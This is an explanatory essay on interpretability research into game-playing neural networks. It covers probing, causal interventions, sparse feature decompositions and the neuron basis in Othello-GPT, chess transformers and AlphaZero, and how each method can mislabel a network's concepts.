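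Interventions worked with both sets of labels. Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe classified one disc as the other colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

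The description in terms of black and white therefore passed a test of whether the network uses it, even though it was the wrong label. In any one position, the player to move is fixed, so turning a black disc white is the same change as turning "mine" into "yours" or the reverse, and both descriptions predict the same new legal moves. The interventions could show that the network uses its record of the board, but not whether it keeps that record in terms of black and white or "mine" and "yours". The evidence for "mine" and "yours" came from how easily probes could read the labels across many positions with different players to move. Nanda and colleagues also found components of the network that use only one side's moves, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

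In chess, too, a low probe score may reflect badly chosen labels, and an encoding that looks complicated may be simple in other terms. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Tracking the board is apparently not limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

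However, the case does not give a general method for finding an agent's own terms. Nanda and colleagues had to think of the better label themselves, and it was another human idea, built from the same facts as the old one. Preferring whichever label a linear probe reads best also assumes that we know which quantities are natural. In their example, a network calculates the gravitational force between two objects, and one of its neurons represents the square of the distance between them. The neuron's activation is linear in squared distance but nonlinear in distance.

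The word "mine" can also mislead by suggesting that the network has a side in the game, when it learned only to continue sequences of random legal moves. The label "on the same side as whoever moves next" fits the evidence just as well. The rule for legal moves is the same for both colours, so a network that uses relative labels can apply one computation to both. An agent trained to win would probably need further distinctions, and Li and colleagues found some evidence that training matters in this way. They changed the network's record of one square at a time and measured the effect on its top prediction. The squares that mattered in the network trained on random games were mostly those that make the move legal, but many others also mattered in a version trained on championship games.

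### The fading of human concepts in a chess transformer

Labels also matter for interpreting the fading of human concepts that Lomasov and colleagues found in their chess transformer. In layer 15, probes for six human concepts scored 50–65%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the probes could detect little of those concepts there. The researchers attribute the drift towards alien representations to training the network to play good moves.

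A duller explanation is that the network has already used the information and no longer keeps it. The network has 270 million parameters (adjustable weights). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) notes that it learned from Stockfish's evaluations. The better-performing probes read only the activations from which the network estimates the merit of its chosen move, and near the end of the network these may contain little besides that estimate. Information about a knight outpost could have contributed to the estimate in earlier layers and then disappeared, much as information about threats and material seems to fade in AlphaZero. Or the deep layers could encode the outpost in a form that linear probes miss, as with disc colours in Othello. In either case, the network could have used the human concept without replacing it with an alien one.

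The high scores in the early layers may also have a simple explanation. Two of the six ideas are pawn advances, one for each side of the board. Because the probes read activations tied to the chosen move, they might partly be detecting that the move is a pawn advance, which would require no strategic understanding.

An intervention could help decide between these readings, but Lomasov and colleagues did not perform one. If altering the outpost direction in an early layer changed the network's preference for moves that establish or attack outposts, that would suggest the network had already used the information by the time it faded in later layers. If the preference did not change, even the early layers' scores of up to 85% would be little evidence of how the network plays. Showing that the deep layers contain alien representations would also require finding out what those layers represent,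 since low scores for six human labels are compatible with many answers.

The Chess960 test has similar problems. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each idea. Lomasov and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 10–20% across all their methods, but for control of the centre, one of the linear methods fell only from 70.6% to 69.2%. To their surprise, probes trained only on Chess960 positions often scored even lower than those trained on ordinary chess. For knight outposts, the same linear method scored 58.9% when trained on Chess960 and 67.9% when trained on ordinary chess. They suggest that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. But the probes trained on Chess960 had to learn how to weigh 1,024 activations from fewer than 240 positions, so they may have lacked data.

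### The limits of intervention

Intervening on a network can create states that it never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a simple geometric example how easily this happens. Suppose that a layer has only two activations, and that for one kind of input they always lie within a circle of radius r around zero. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are then normal states. But if a researcher takes the first activation from one and the second from the other, the result is (r, r), which lies at a distance of

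√(r² + r²) = r√2

from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention push real networks into unusual states of this sort.

The unusual state is harmless if its difference from normal states doesn't affect the later layers. But it may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that plays no role in normal operation but happens to produce the expected answer. In chess, pushing activations far along an "unsafe king" direction might produce defensive moves through a pathway that never operates in a real game, so the moves wouldn't show that the program normally uses that direction.

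Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from normal ones did not expose the false successes. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", false successes tended to produce activations closer to normal than genuine successes did. Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially prone to false successes. With most kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of such a method's successes on this task came mainly through the pathways.

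The problem seems less common in unmodified networks. In two families of models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons working outside their normal range. In a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one task when they deliberately excluded the most important directions from the search. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

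If anything, this makes the Othello interventions more impressive. Li and colleagues also changed boards into positions that no legal game could reach, and the network's predictions averaged only 0.06 errors. The network had certainly not met these states in training. But it had to produce the right set of legal moves for each of 1,000 different boards, which a stray pathway would be very unlikely to do. Liu and Chen's tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathway could succeed by pushing the output toward the right one.

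An intervention can also fail even when the network uses the concept. In Othello-GPT, researchers had to alter several layers before the predictions changed reliably, perhaps because the original information still reached later layers. A network may also have more than one way to compute the same answer. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has shortcuts for nearly full boards. Altering the board representation still changed its predictions in the second half of games, so the network does use that representation, though apparently it does not always depend on it.

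Sometimes a network uses information that does not decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, on puzzles where an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output favours another. Probes could still decode later moves of the winning line in these positions. Disabling a connection that carries this information made the winning move less probable, so the network was using the information even though it would have played a different move anyway. Looking only at the chosen moves would not have revealed this.

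The researchers suspected that the late layers were favouring safe moves over sacrifices. They altered the activations to weaken the policy's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats, as Stockfish scores them. The network then solved 92.4% of the puzzles, up from 88.6%, while changes in random directions had a much smaller effect. The same change restored the right answer in 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles where the network had overridden it.

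These results are good evidence that the direction affects the balance between safe and aggressive play, but much weaker evidence that the network has Stockfish's concept of a threat. Sandmann and colleagues found the direction by calculating which change in the activations would shift the policy's preference for such moves, so it was likely to affect those moves whatever concept the network uses. They describe Stockfish's scores as proxies because they do not know how the network represents safety. Some of Stockfish's other concepts also gave directions that worked better than random ones.

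The same uncertainty would remain if changing AlphaZero's activations along the direction found by a king-safety probe made it defend more. The direction might instead represent the number of enemy pieces near the king, and changing that could also make AlphaZero defend more. Harding's control condition suggests separating the two by changing the king-safety probe's output while keeping the enemy-piece probe's output fixed, and then doing the reverse. Harding recommends controlling for many properties, including some that no existing human concept captures. But if two properties are closely correlated in the training data, it may be impossible to change one without the other. She suggests that in some such cases there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

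## Entangled features and rival descriptions

Concepts are entangled when they vary together, so researchers cannot easily measure or change one without the other. People use the word for at least four situations, which differ in their cause: the rules of the game, the choice of positions, the way the network stores information, and a mismatch between a broad human concept and the network's narrower distinctions.

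The rules of chess tie some concepts together. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen in an absolute pin, which would expose its own king to an enemy piece if it left the line between them. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e4, and Black has a rook on e8 with nothing else between them. The rook can capture the queen. A researcher testing whether a network responds to this threat in particular might want the same position without it, but cannot remove the threat without changing something else that matters in chess. Moving the queen to another file puts White's king in check, which makes the position illegal if it is Black's turn. Removing the rook or adding a pawn on e6 avoids the check but changes the material.

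Concepts can also be correlated only because of which positions the researchers sampled. For this reason, an activation that detects a certain central formation also predicted rooks on a1 and a8 in grandmaster games. No rule of chess connects the formation to the rooks, so a researcher who suspects the correlation can remove it by composing positions that have one without the other.

Several features in a network may share the same neurons. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its output is one of the activations. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features to store than neurons gives each feature its own direction in the activations instead of its own neuron. With only two neurons, three features can point in directions 120° apart. If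 one of them is fully active, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −½, so a later layer can still separate the active feature from the others. If two are fully active at once, the reading along each of their directions is only 1 − ½ = ½. Superposition works well as long as few features are active at a time.

A network may have many narrow features where people have one concept. A chess player thinks of a pin as one idea, but a network might have one feature for knights pinned by bishops and another for rooks pinned by queens. A linear probe for pins could add these features together and score well, even though the network has no general feature for pins.

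### A high score for the wrong concept

A probe can do very well on a concept the agent lacks. Suppose a researcher tests a probe for whether White can capture Black's queen, using 1,000 positions with White to move. White can capture the queen in exactly 500 of them, and the capture is profitable in 450. In the other 50 it is not, perhaps because White would lose a queen in return, or because the capturing piece was guarding against mate. If the agent encodes only whether White can capture the queen profitably, and the probe has nothing else to work with, the probe can still classify 950 of the 1,000 positions correctly.

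The probe will answer "yes" in the 450 positions with a profitable capture and "no" in the other 550. If the researcher's label is "White can capture the queen", the probe gets

450 + 500 = 950

positions right, or 95%. On the normalised scale that McGrath and colleagues use for yes-or-no concepts, its score is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. Most researchers would take this as strong evidence that the agent represents whether White can capture the queen. In fact the agent treats an unprofitable capture and an impossible one alike.

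The two descriptions give the same answer in 950 of the positions, so only the 50 unprofitable captures can help to decide between them. A score of 0.90 would also fit an agent that represents "White can capture the queen" imperfectly, so that the probe makes 50 errors scattered over all the positions. Only two or three of those errors would then be likely to fall among the unprofitable captures. If the agent encodes profitable captures instead, all 50 errors fall there.

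The score also depends on the mix of positions the researcher chooses. If half of the 500 captures had been unprofitable, the same probe would have got 250 + 500 = 750 right, and its normalised score would have dropped to 0.50 without any change in the agent.

The test is harder on a real network because its activations also record where the pieces stand. A probe might use this information to get some of the unprofitable captures right even if the network never represents the distinction. Researchers also rarely know in advance which rival description to test. McGrath and colleagues suggest looking for what a probe's successes or failures have in common, as they did with their probe's worst errors, and refining the concept accordingly.

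Refining a concept can go on for a long time. "Profitably" might mean that the capture wins material, or that it improves White's chances of winning the game. The two meanings usually agree, but they can differ, as when the capture lets Black force a draw by perpetual check. Each further distinction depends on rarer positions, and if content is indeterminate, refinement need not end in a single correct description.

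### Breaking activations into sparse features

In sparse decomposition, researchers break the activations into many features and then look for names for them, whereas in probing they choose a human concept first and then look for it. They hope the decomposition will separate features that share neurons.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network has 15 layers and keeps 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between squares, and an MLP, which processes each square on its own.

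To decompose an MLP, they trained a transcoder, a simpler network that imitates the MLP's output. For each square it computes

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

Here x is the list of 1,024 numbers that enters the MLP. The matrix W_E and the constants b_E turn it into 16,384 scores, one for each feature. The Top-K step keeps the 30 largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction, a list of 1,024 numbers stored in W_D. The transcoder multiplies the direction of each of the 30 remaining features by its score, then adds the results and the constants b_D to get ŷ. Training adjusts W_E, b_E, W_D and b_D to bring ŷ as close as possible to the MLP's actual output.

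Since only 30 features can contribute at a time, training favours features that capture frequently recurring patterns. Lin and colleagues trained on 800 million squares, or about 12.5 million positions, from human games on the website Lichess. They supplied no chess concepts, but they chose the number of features and the limit of 30. They decomposed the attention parts in a similar way, using features that also show which square the information came from. Together, the decompositions produced 491,520 features across the network. The features account for more than 60% of the variation in every part's output, but up to 40% could be unexplained in the worst cases.

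To name a feature, the researchers looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed what those squares had in common, and wrote a rule that a program could check. They then computed

precision = squares where the feature is active and the rule holds / squares where the feature is active

recall = squares where the feature is active and the rule holds / squares where the rule holds

In the queen example, the feature that encodes profitable captures has a precision of 100% for the rule "White can capture the queen", because it is active only when White can do so. Its recall is 90%, because it is active in 450 of the 500 positions where the rule holds. Lin and colleagues report precision and recall for 21 features, including the following.

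| Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands on it | 100% | 100% |
| One of the player's pawns can capture an enemy piece on it | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The player's knight can reach it | 100% | 61.3% |
| It has the same colour as the square of the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| The enemy queen threatens to give mate on it | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The player's rook or queen stands on it and will be lost to a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |

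The feature for enemy knights matches its human description perfectly in the sample. This is the easiest case, since the network's input already marks the knights. The feature for squares of the king's colour is never active on a square of the wrong colour, but it misses more than nine in ten of the right ones. In one of the paper's illustrations, such a feature is active on every square of the king's colour, so its activation apparently also depends on some condition missing from the rule. High precision with low recall therefore suggests that the feature is narrower than the human concept.

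The feature in the last row matches its description less closely. The nearest description the researchers found is "A check that costs the player a rook or queen". For every 1,000 squares where the feature is active, this rule holds on 715. At a recall of 11.6%, these would be only a small part of the about 6,200 squares where the rule holds. The feature therefore misses most of the human concept, and more than a quarter of its activity falls outside it.

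Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting or absorption. Splitting occurs when several narrower features each cover part of a concept, and absorption when a general feature is inactive wherever a more specific one applies. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) illustrates absorption with a language model that has one feature for words starting with the letter L and another for the word "lion". The "lion" feature may keep the general one from being active on that word. Similarly, a chess feature for endangered rooks might be inactive whenever a feature for rooks lost to a check is active.

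Low recall can also come from the decomposition method. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a Top-K method can switch off a feature with a positive score just because enough others score higher. On a busy square, a feature for endangered rooks could rank 31st and count as inactive. Lin and colleagues also ignored activity below 10% of a feature's maximum. They think weak activity on irrelevant squares still lowers some of the precision figures.

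The 21 features were selected for being interpretable, so they do not show what share of the network's features have human names. Some affect its play. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity onto a square where a capture would give checkmate, the probability of that capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) provide a more representative sample in *Chessformer*. They trained a transcoder on two layers of an early version of Maia-3, a network that predicts human players' moves. They obtained 8,192 features, whose order is arbitrary, and annotated the first 20 from each layer. In six of the 38 descriptions they give, they say only that the feature is not interpretable, and in a seventh that it is not fully interpretable.

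Most of the other features are much narrower than the ideas in a chess book. The sample contains one for an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop and one for an enemy minor piece on the edge of the board pinned to a rook, but none for pins in general. Several features relate to king safety. One marks an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, another marks the player's own king when it is vulnerable in the corner, and a third marks an enemy pawn in the corner that shelters the king. A probe for king safety could draw on all of these, so its success would not mean that the network combines them into a single assessment.

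The descriptions are sometimes too coarse. Those of two features from the same layer, squares "contested" and "controlled" by pawns of both sides, mean the same thing. The features presumably differ in some way that the annotators did not notice or could not put into words. Monroe and colleagues based their descriptions on the positions where each feature was most active, and they give no precision or recall. Lin and colleagues' matches with human concepts are more telling because Leela Chess Zero learned from self-play, whereas Maia-3 learned from human games.

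### Whether sparse features are the agent's own

Treating sparse features as the agent's basic concepts assumes that its activations divide into features in one correct way. The view is appealing because researchers did not choose the features in advance, and many turn out to have a clear meaning. If it were right, researchers could settle disputes over rival descriptions by checking which description fits a feature.

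In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in language models. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units do not break down into smaller ones. A sparse autoencoder is like a transcoder, but it reconstructs its input activations instead of approximating the network's next step. They compared autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small.

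Researchers tested whether the feature sets of smaller autoencoders were complete by inserting features from larger ones. Features that made the reconstruction worse were repeating information the smaller sets already had. But many features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller sets were missing information.

A larger set of features may capture more, but its features can often be split into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features, and these often broke down into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. In their simplified example of the cause, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn these six basic features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn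 all nine combinations and use only one at a time. Since training rewards sparseness, the larger autoencoder will tend to learn features like "blue square", even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

The narrow chess features could have the same origin. Monroe and colleagues penalised their transcoder for active features, which favours combining "enemy knight" with "pinned by a bishop" in one feature. Lin and colleagues' limit of 30 has a similar effect, because a combined feature leaves room for another one. The splitting of a human concept may therefore come from the decomposition and not from the agent. The network might have a broad concept of a pin that the method broke up.

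Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features if their random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of them on the same data in the same order, varying only those weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the two directions were close enough. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of the features were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

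Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other run was almost unrelated. So a clear description does not show that a feature belongs to the network in any deeper sense. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of sparse features is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model uses.

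Their results matter for the chess work because Top-K autoencoders depended more on the starting weights than an older type did, and Lin and colleagues used a Top-K method without reporting a second run. A second run would very probably produce the feature for enemy knights again. It is much less certain to produce a feature with the same odd overlap with rooks and queens lost to a check.

More recent work on language models makes the disagreement between runs look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature how likely a similar one is to appear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered little individually and responded mostly to rare surface details of the text. Groups of them, however,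 reflected a small region of the activations that every run found but divided differently.

A simplified chess case shows how this could happen. Suppose a network stores two quantities, the danger to the king from the left (a) and from the right (b). One run might describe them with directions for a and b, and another with directions for the total danger, s = a + b, and the imbalance, d = a − b. Because

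a = (s + d)/2 and b = (s − d)/2

the two descriptions contain exactly the same information. If nothing about the network favours one pair over the other, researchers can be confident that it tracks the danger to the king in two respects, without being able to say which two.

### The case for single neurons

Some researchers propose avoiding the problem by returning to the study of individual neurons. A neuron is part of the network itself, so what it responds to does not depend on how someone trained a second network. For years this approach looked hopeless because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that this impression was largely mistaken.

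In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but he says that improving the network's architecture, without changing its size or training data, makes 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He blames the earlier confusion on flaws in the architecture and weak tools for studying it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons in general have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

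Research on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace which parts of a model produce its output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe neurons concisely and predict when each will be active.

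In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

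A computation that involves many neurons may be hard to understand even if each neuron is clear. In inneratom-ai's tests on 23 open language models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

These results concern language and image models, and the evidence from chess is mixed. McGrath and colleagues took the success of their sparse probes, which use few activations, as a sign that parts of AlphaZero specialise in functions that partly match human concepts. But a sparse probe can succeed even if some of the neurons it uses have more than one function. Lin and colleagues made a more direct comparison by asking three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, to score from 1 to 5 how consistently different units were active.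 MLP neurons averaged 2.05, and the transcoder's features averaged 4.15.

That is a large gap, but the players judged the neurons by when they were active, and the same kind of evidence made the "John" neuron look inconsistent. A chess neuron might be active for a knight fork in one position and an undefended queen in another, and in both cases raise the probability of a capture on a particular square. Nobody seems to have repeated Shone and Dunlap's kind of analysis on a chess network, so it remains open whether its neurons would look more consistent if judged by their effects.

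Even after finding the right units, researchers would still have to describe them. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, and the inputs that activate a neuron form such a set whether or not people have a word for it. On this definition, a neuron that responds to tigers and cars seems to mix two concepts only because the human vocabulary separates them. One Chessformer feature marks either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a central pawn. The decomposition may have lumped together two things that a chess player would consider different. But both are typical of the opening, before the rooks have moved and the centre has settled, so the feature may be responding to something about that stage of the game that players have no name for.

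## Concepts extracted from AlphaZero without human labels

Researchers can also start from AlphaZero's choices, rather than from human concepts or the activations. When its tree search ranks one line of play above another, some feature of the preferred line presumably explains the ranking, and researchers can look for a direction in the activations that tracks that feature. Lisa Schut and her co-authors at Google DeepMind tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), later revised as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They hoped to find chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to grandmasters.

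### Human and machine knowledge as overlapping sets

Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. H is what people know, and M is what the machine knows, including the abilities that come with this knowledge. Probes for human concepts can only find what is in the overlap, M ∩ H. Schut and colleagues look for concepts in M − H, the part of the machine's knowledge that people don't share. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was very strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators.

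M − H includes new ways of using familiar ideas as well as entirely new ideas. A grandmaster might know every idea behind one of AlphaZero's plans, but the plan would still belong to M − H if no human player would think to combine those ideas in that position.

The picture also assumes that we can tell when a human concept and a machine concept are the same, which requires a rule for what counts as one concept. Suppose AlphaZero recognizes when a bishop pins a knight but has no general concept of a pin. We could put this narrower concept in the overlap, because any chess player can understand it, or in M − H, because players don't normally treat it as a separate idea.

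Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". They use "knowledge" to mean information that helps to solve a task, as knowing what a beak is helps someone recognise birds. They use "unit" to mean that the concept contains no irrelevant information. They test for both by checking whether one agent can pass the concept on to another, which then does better at the task. This definition is much narrower than the one in McGrath and colleagues' earlier probing study of AlphaZero, which allowed any function from positions to numbers. Even the random numbers that McGrath and colleagues gave to positions would count as a concept under that earlier definition, but Schut and colleagues' definition excludes them because knowing them helps nobody play chess.

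They look only for dynamic concepts, which show up over a sequence of positions. In her Oxford thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) uses a car to explain the difference between static and dynamic concepts. Being on the highway is a static concept because it can be identified from a single moment, while acceleration is dynamic. In chess, a player's space advantage is static and a plan to gain space is dynamic. The method assumes that one or more concepts underlie every plan, and that similar plans in similar positions share the same concepts.

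### From a disagreement to a vector

To find promising positions, the researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from a wide range of openings. They then compared two versions of the program from late in its training, both stronger than any human. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so by the standard formula the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which the two policies favoured different moves and the difference mattered according to the stronger version's evaluation. AlphaZero must have learned any concepts found only in the stronger version late in training, so these concepts are more likely to be complex and unfamiliar to people.

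For each position they ran the tree search and took the line that AlphaZero preferred. They contrasted it with a worse line from the same search, one with a lower value or fewer visits. If the two lines had similar values and visit counts, they discarded the pair, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They then recorded a layer's activations after each move, z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one, and looked for a concept vector v that solves

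minimise ‖v‖₁

such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

Here T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small favours a sparse vector, as in the earlier probes, and is meant to make the concept minimal. The constraints require v to score the preferred line at least as high as the worse one at every step.

The researchers adapt the constraints to the kind of plan. If AlphaZero chose its line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. If the concept matters only for the side carrying out the plan, they use every second position. They also add worse lines that branch off later in the preferred line, up to five steps before its end. Each added line rules out some candidate vectors, and they hope this makes v less likely to respond to several unrelated things.

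As printed, the problem is trivially solved by setting every entry of v to zero, since both sides of each inequality are then zero and no vector has a smaller sum. A working version must exclude this solution, but neither the equations in the 2025 paper nor the appendix of the 2023 preprint includes a margin or a normalisation that would do so. A common remedy is to add a margin, which requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher under v at each step.

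The remedy can affect which concept comes out. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the lines last two steps. At the first step, the first activation is 4 higher in the preferred line than in the worse one, and at the second step it is the same in both. The second activation is 1 higher at both steps. With a margin of 1 at every step, the solution is

v = (0, 1)

because only the second activation separates the lines throughout. If the rule instead fixes the average advantage at 1 and allows ties at single steps, the solution is

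v = (½, 0)

which ignores the second activation completely. Both rules follow the published description equally well, and they choose different activations to stand for the concept.

A real layer allows far more freedom. At layer 19, v has 16,384 entries, but if the lines are ten steps long and there are five worse lines, the search gives at most 50 inequalities. Some vector will almost always satisfy so few conditions, so v's fit to the position it came from is hardly evidence of a concept, and the evidence has to come from other positions.

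Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. They fitted vectors to 80% of the examples and counted how often the constraints held on the rest. At layer 19, they report 99% for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for the themes of the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of chess puzzles sorted by strategic idea), and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. An arbitrary vector would get a single comparison right about half the time, so 76% is well above chance but far from perfect. For the pieces, as few as ten examples were often enough. The method can therefore recover a concept from a set of examples that share it. The task is harder without labels, because each of the 3,974 positions has to be solved separately and nobody knows in advance which other positions share its concept.

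### Teaching an earlier version of AlphaZero

The first filter tests whether a vector represents something another agent can learn. For each vector v, the researchers looked for prototypes, which are positions that exemplify the concept. They sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, ran the search on each, and kept those in which the preferred line scored at least as high on v as a worse line at every step.

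In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

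The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero itself, which can already play chess but should not yet know the concept. The researchers measure what it knows by

overlap = test prototypes on which student and teacher favour the same move / all test prototypes

where the teacher is the fully trained network. They choose the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, presumably because no suitable checkpoint disagreed with the teacher often enough. Most candidates therefore dropped out before any teaching, for being too familiar to the student rather than too hard to learn.

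The researchers divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They train the student to match the teacher's policy on the training set, by reducing

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes x. The quantity KL is zero when the two policies give every move the same probability, and grows as they diverge. After 50 passes through the training set, they check how often the student and the teacher favour the same move on the test set. For comparison, they train another copy of the student on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games, again with the teacher's policy as the answer.

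Students trained on a concept's prototypes learned to match the teacher on unseen prototypes faster than students trained on random positions. In six examples from Schut's thesis, the student was a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps, and training on prototypes raised its play on them to a level that AlphaZero took between 64,000 and 256,000 steps to reach. This comparison overstates the benefit of training on prototypes, since the student could copy a finished player while AlphaZero had to discover good moves through self-play. The comparison with random positions is fairer because both students copied the same teacher.

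This result is the best evidence that the vectors represent something real. The student could not have memorised the answers to the test positions, so the prototypes must share something that helps a network choose moves. If a vector fitted only accidental features of the position it came from, the prototypes chosen with it would be unlikely to have this in common.

But the prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so part of their advantage must be general. They may be more instructive, for example because they contain more situations in which a weak player goes wrong. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would bring no improvement, but the comparison they describe is with random positions. A more informative comparison would be with positions that an arbitrary vector selects by the same rule. Even an arbitrary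 vector could favour positions from one type of opening or endgame, and practice on some of those would probably help with the others.

The student's level also limits what the test can show about new concepts. McGrath and colleagues' probes recovered many human concepts only weakly before about 32,000 training steps, so a student from 16,000 steps may still have much ordinary chess to learn. If it improves on a set of prototypes, it may have learned either an idea unknown to grandmasters or a basic one such as king safety.

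The student also never sees v, only positions and the teacher's move probabilities, so any other vector that selected the same prototypes would have passed the test equally well. This is the problem of coextensive concepts again, in a mild form, since two vectors need to agree only on the sampled positions. The lessons can show that a group of positions belongs together for choosing moves, but not which of several descriptions of the group AlphaZero's activations encode.

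The filter also discards concepts that a weaker network cannot learn quickly from examples. Some of AlphaZero's distinctions may be useful only to a network that already has many others, so a student network from early in training would gain little from them. Losing these matters little if the aim is to find teaching material. But the surviving vectors are a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected them for being learnable.

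### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter is meant to keep only concepts that are new to people. Schut and colleagues point out that novelty is hard to judge from a description, because describing a new idea in ordinary language makes it sound like existing ones. They look for a numerical measure instead, and begin by asking whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack.

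The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. For several layers, they calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them all. They used rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
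|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last layer before the outputs divide) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

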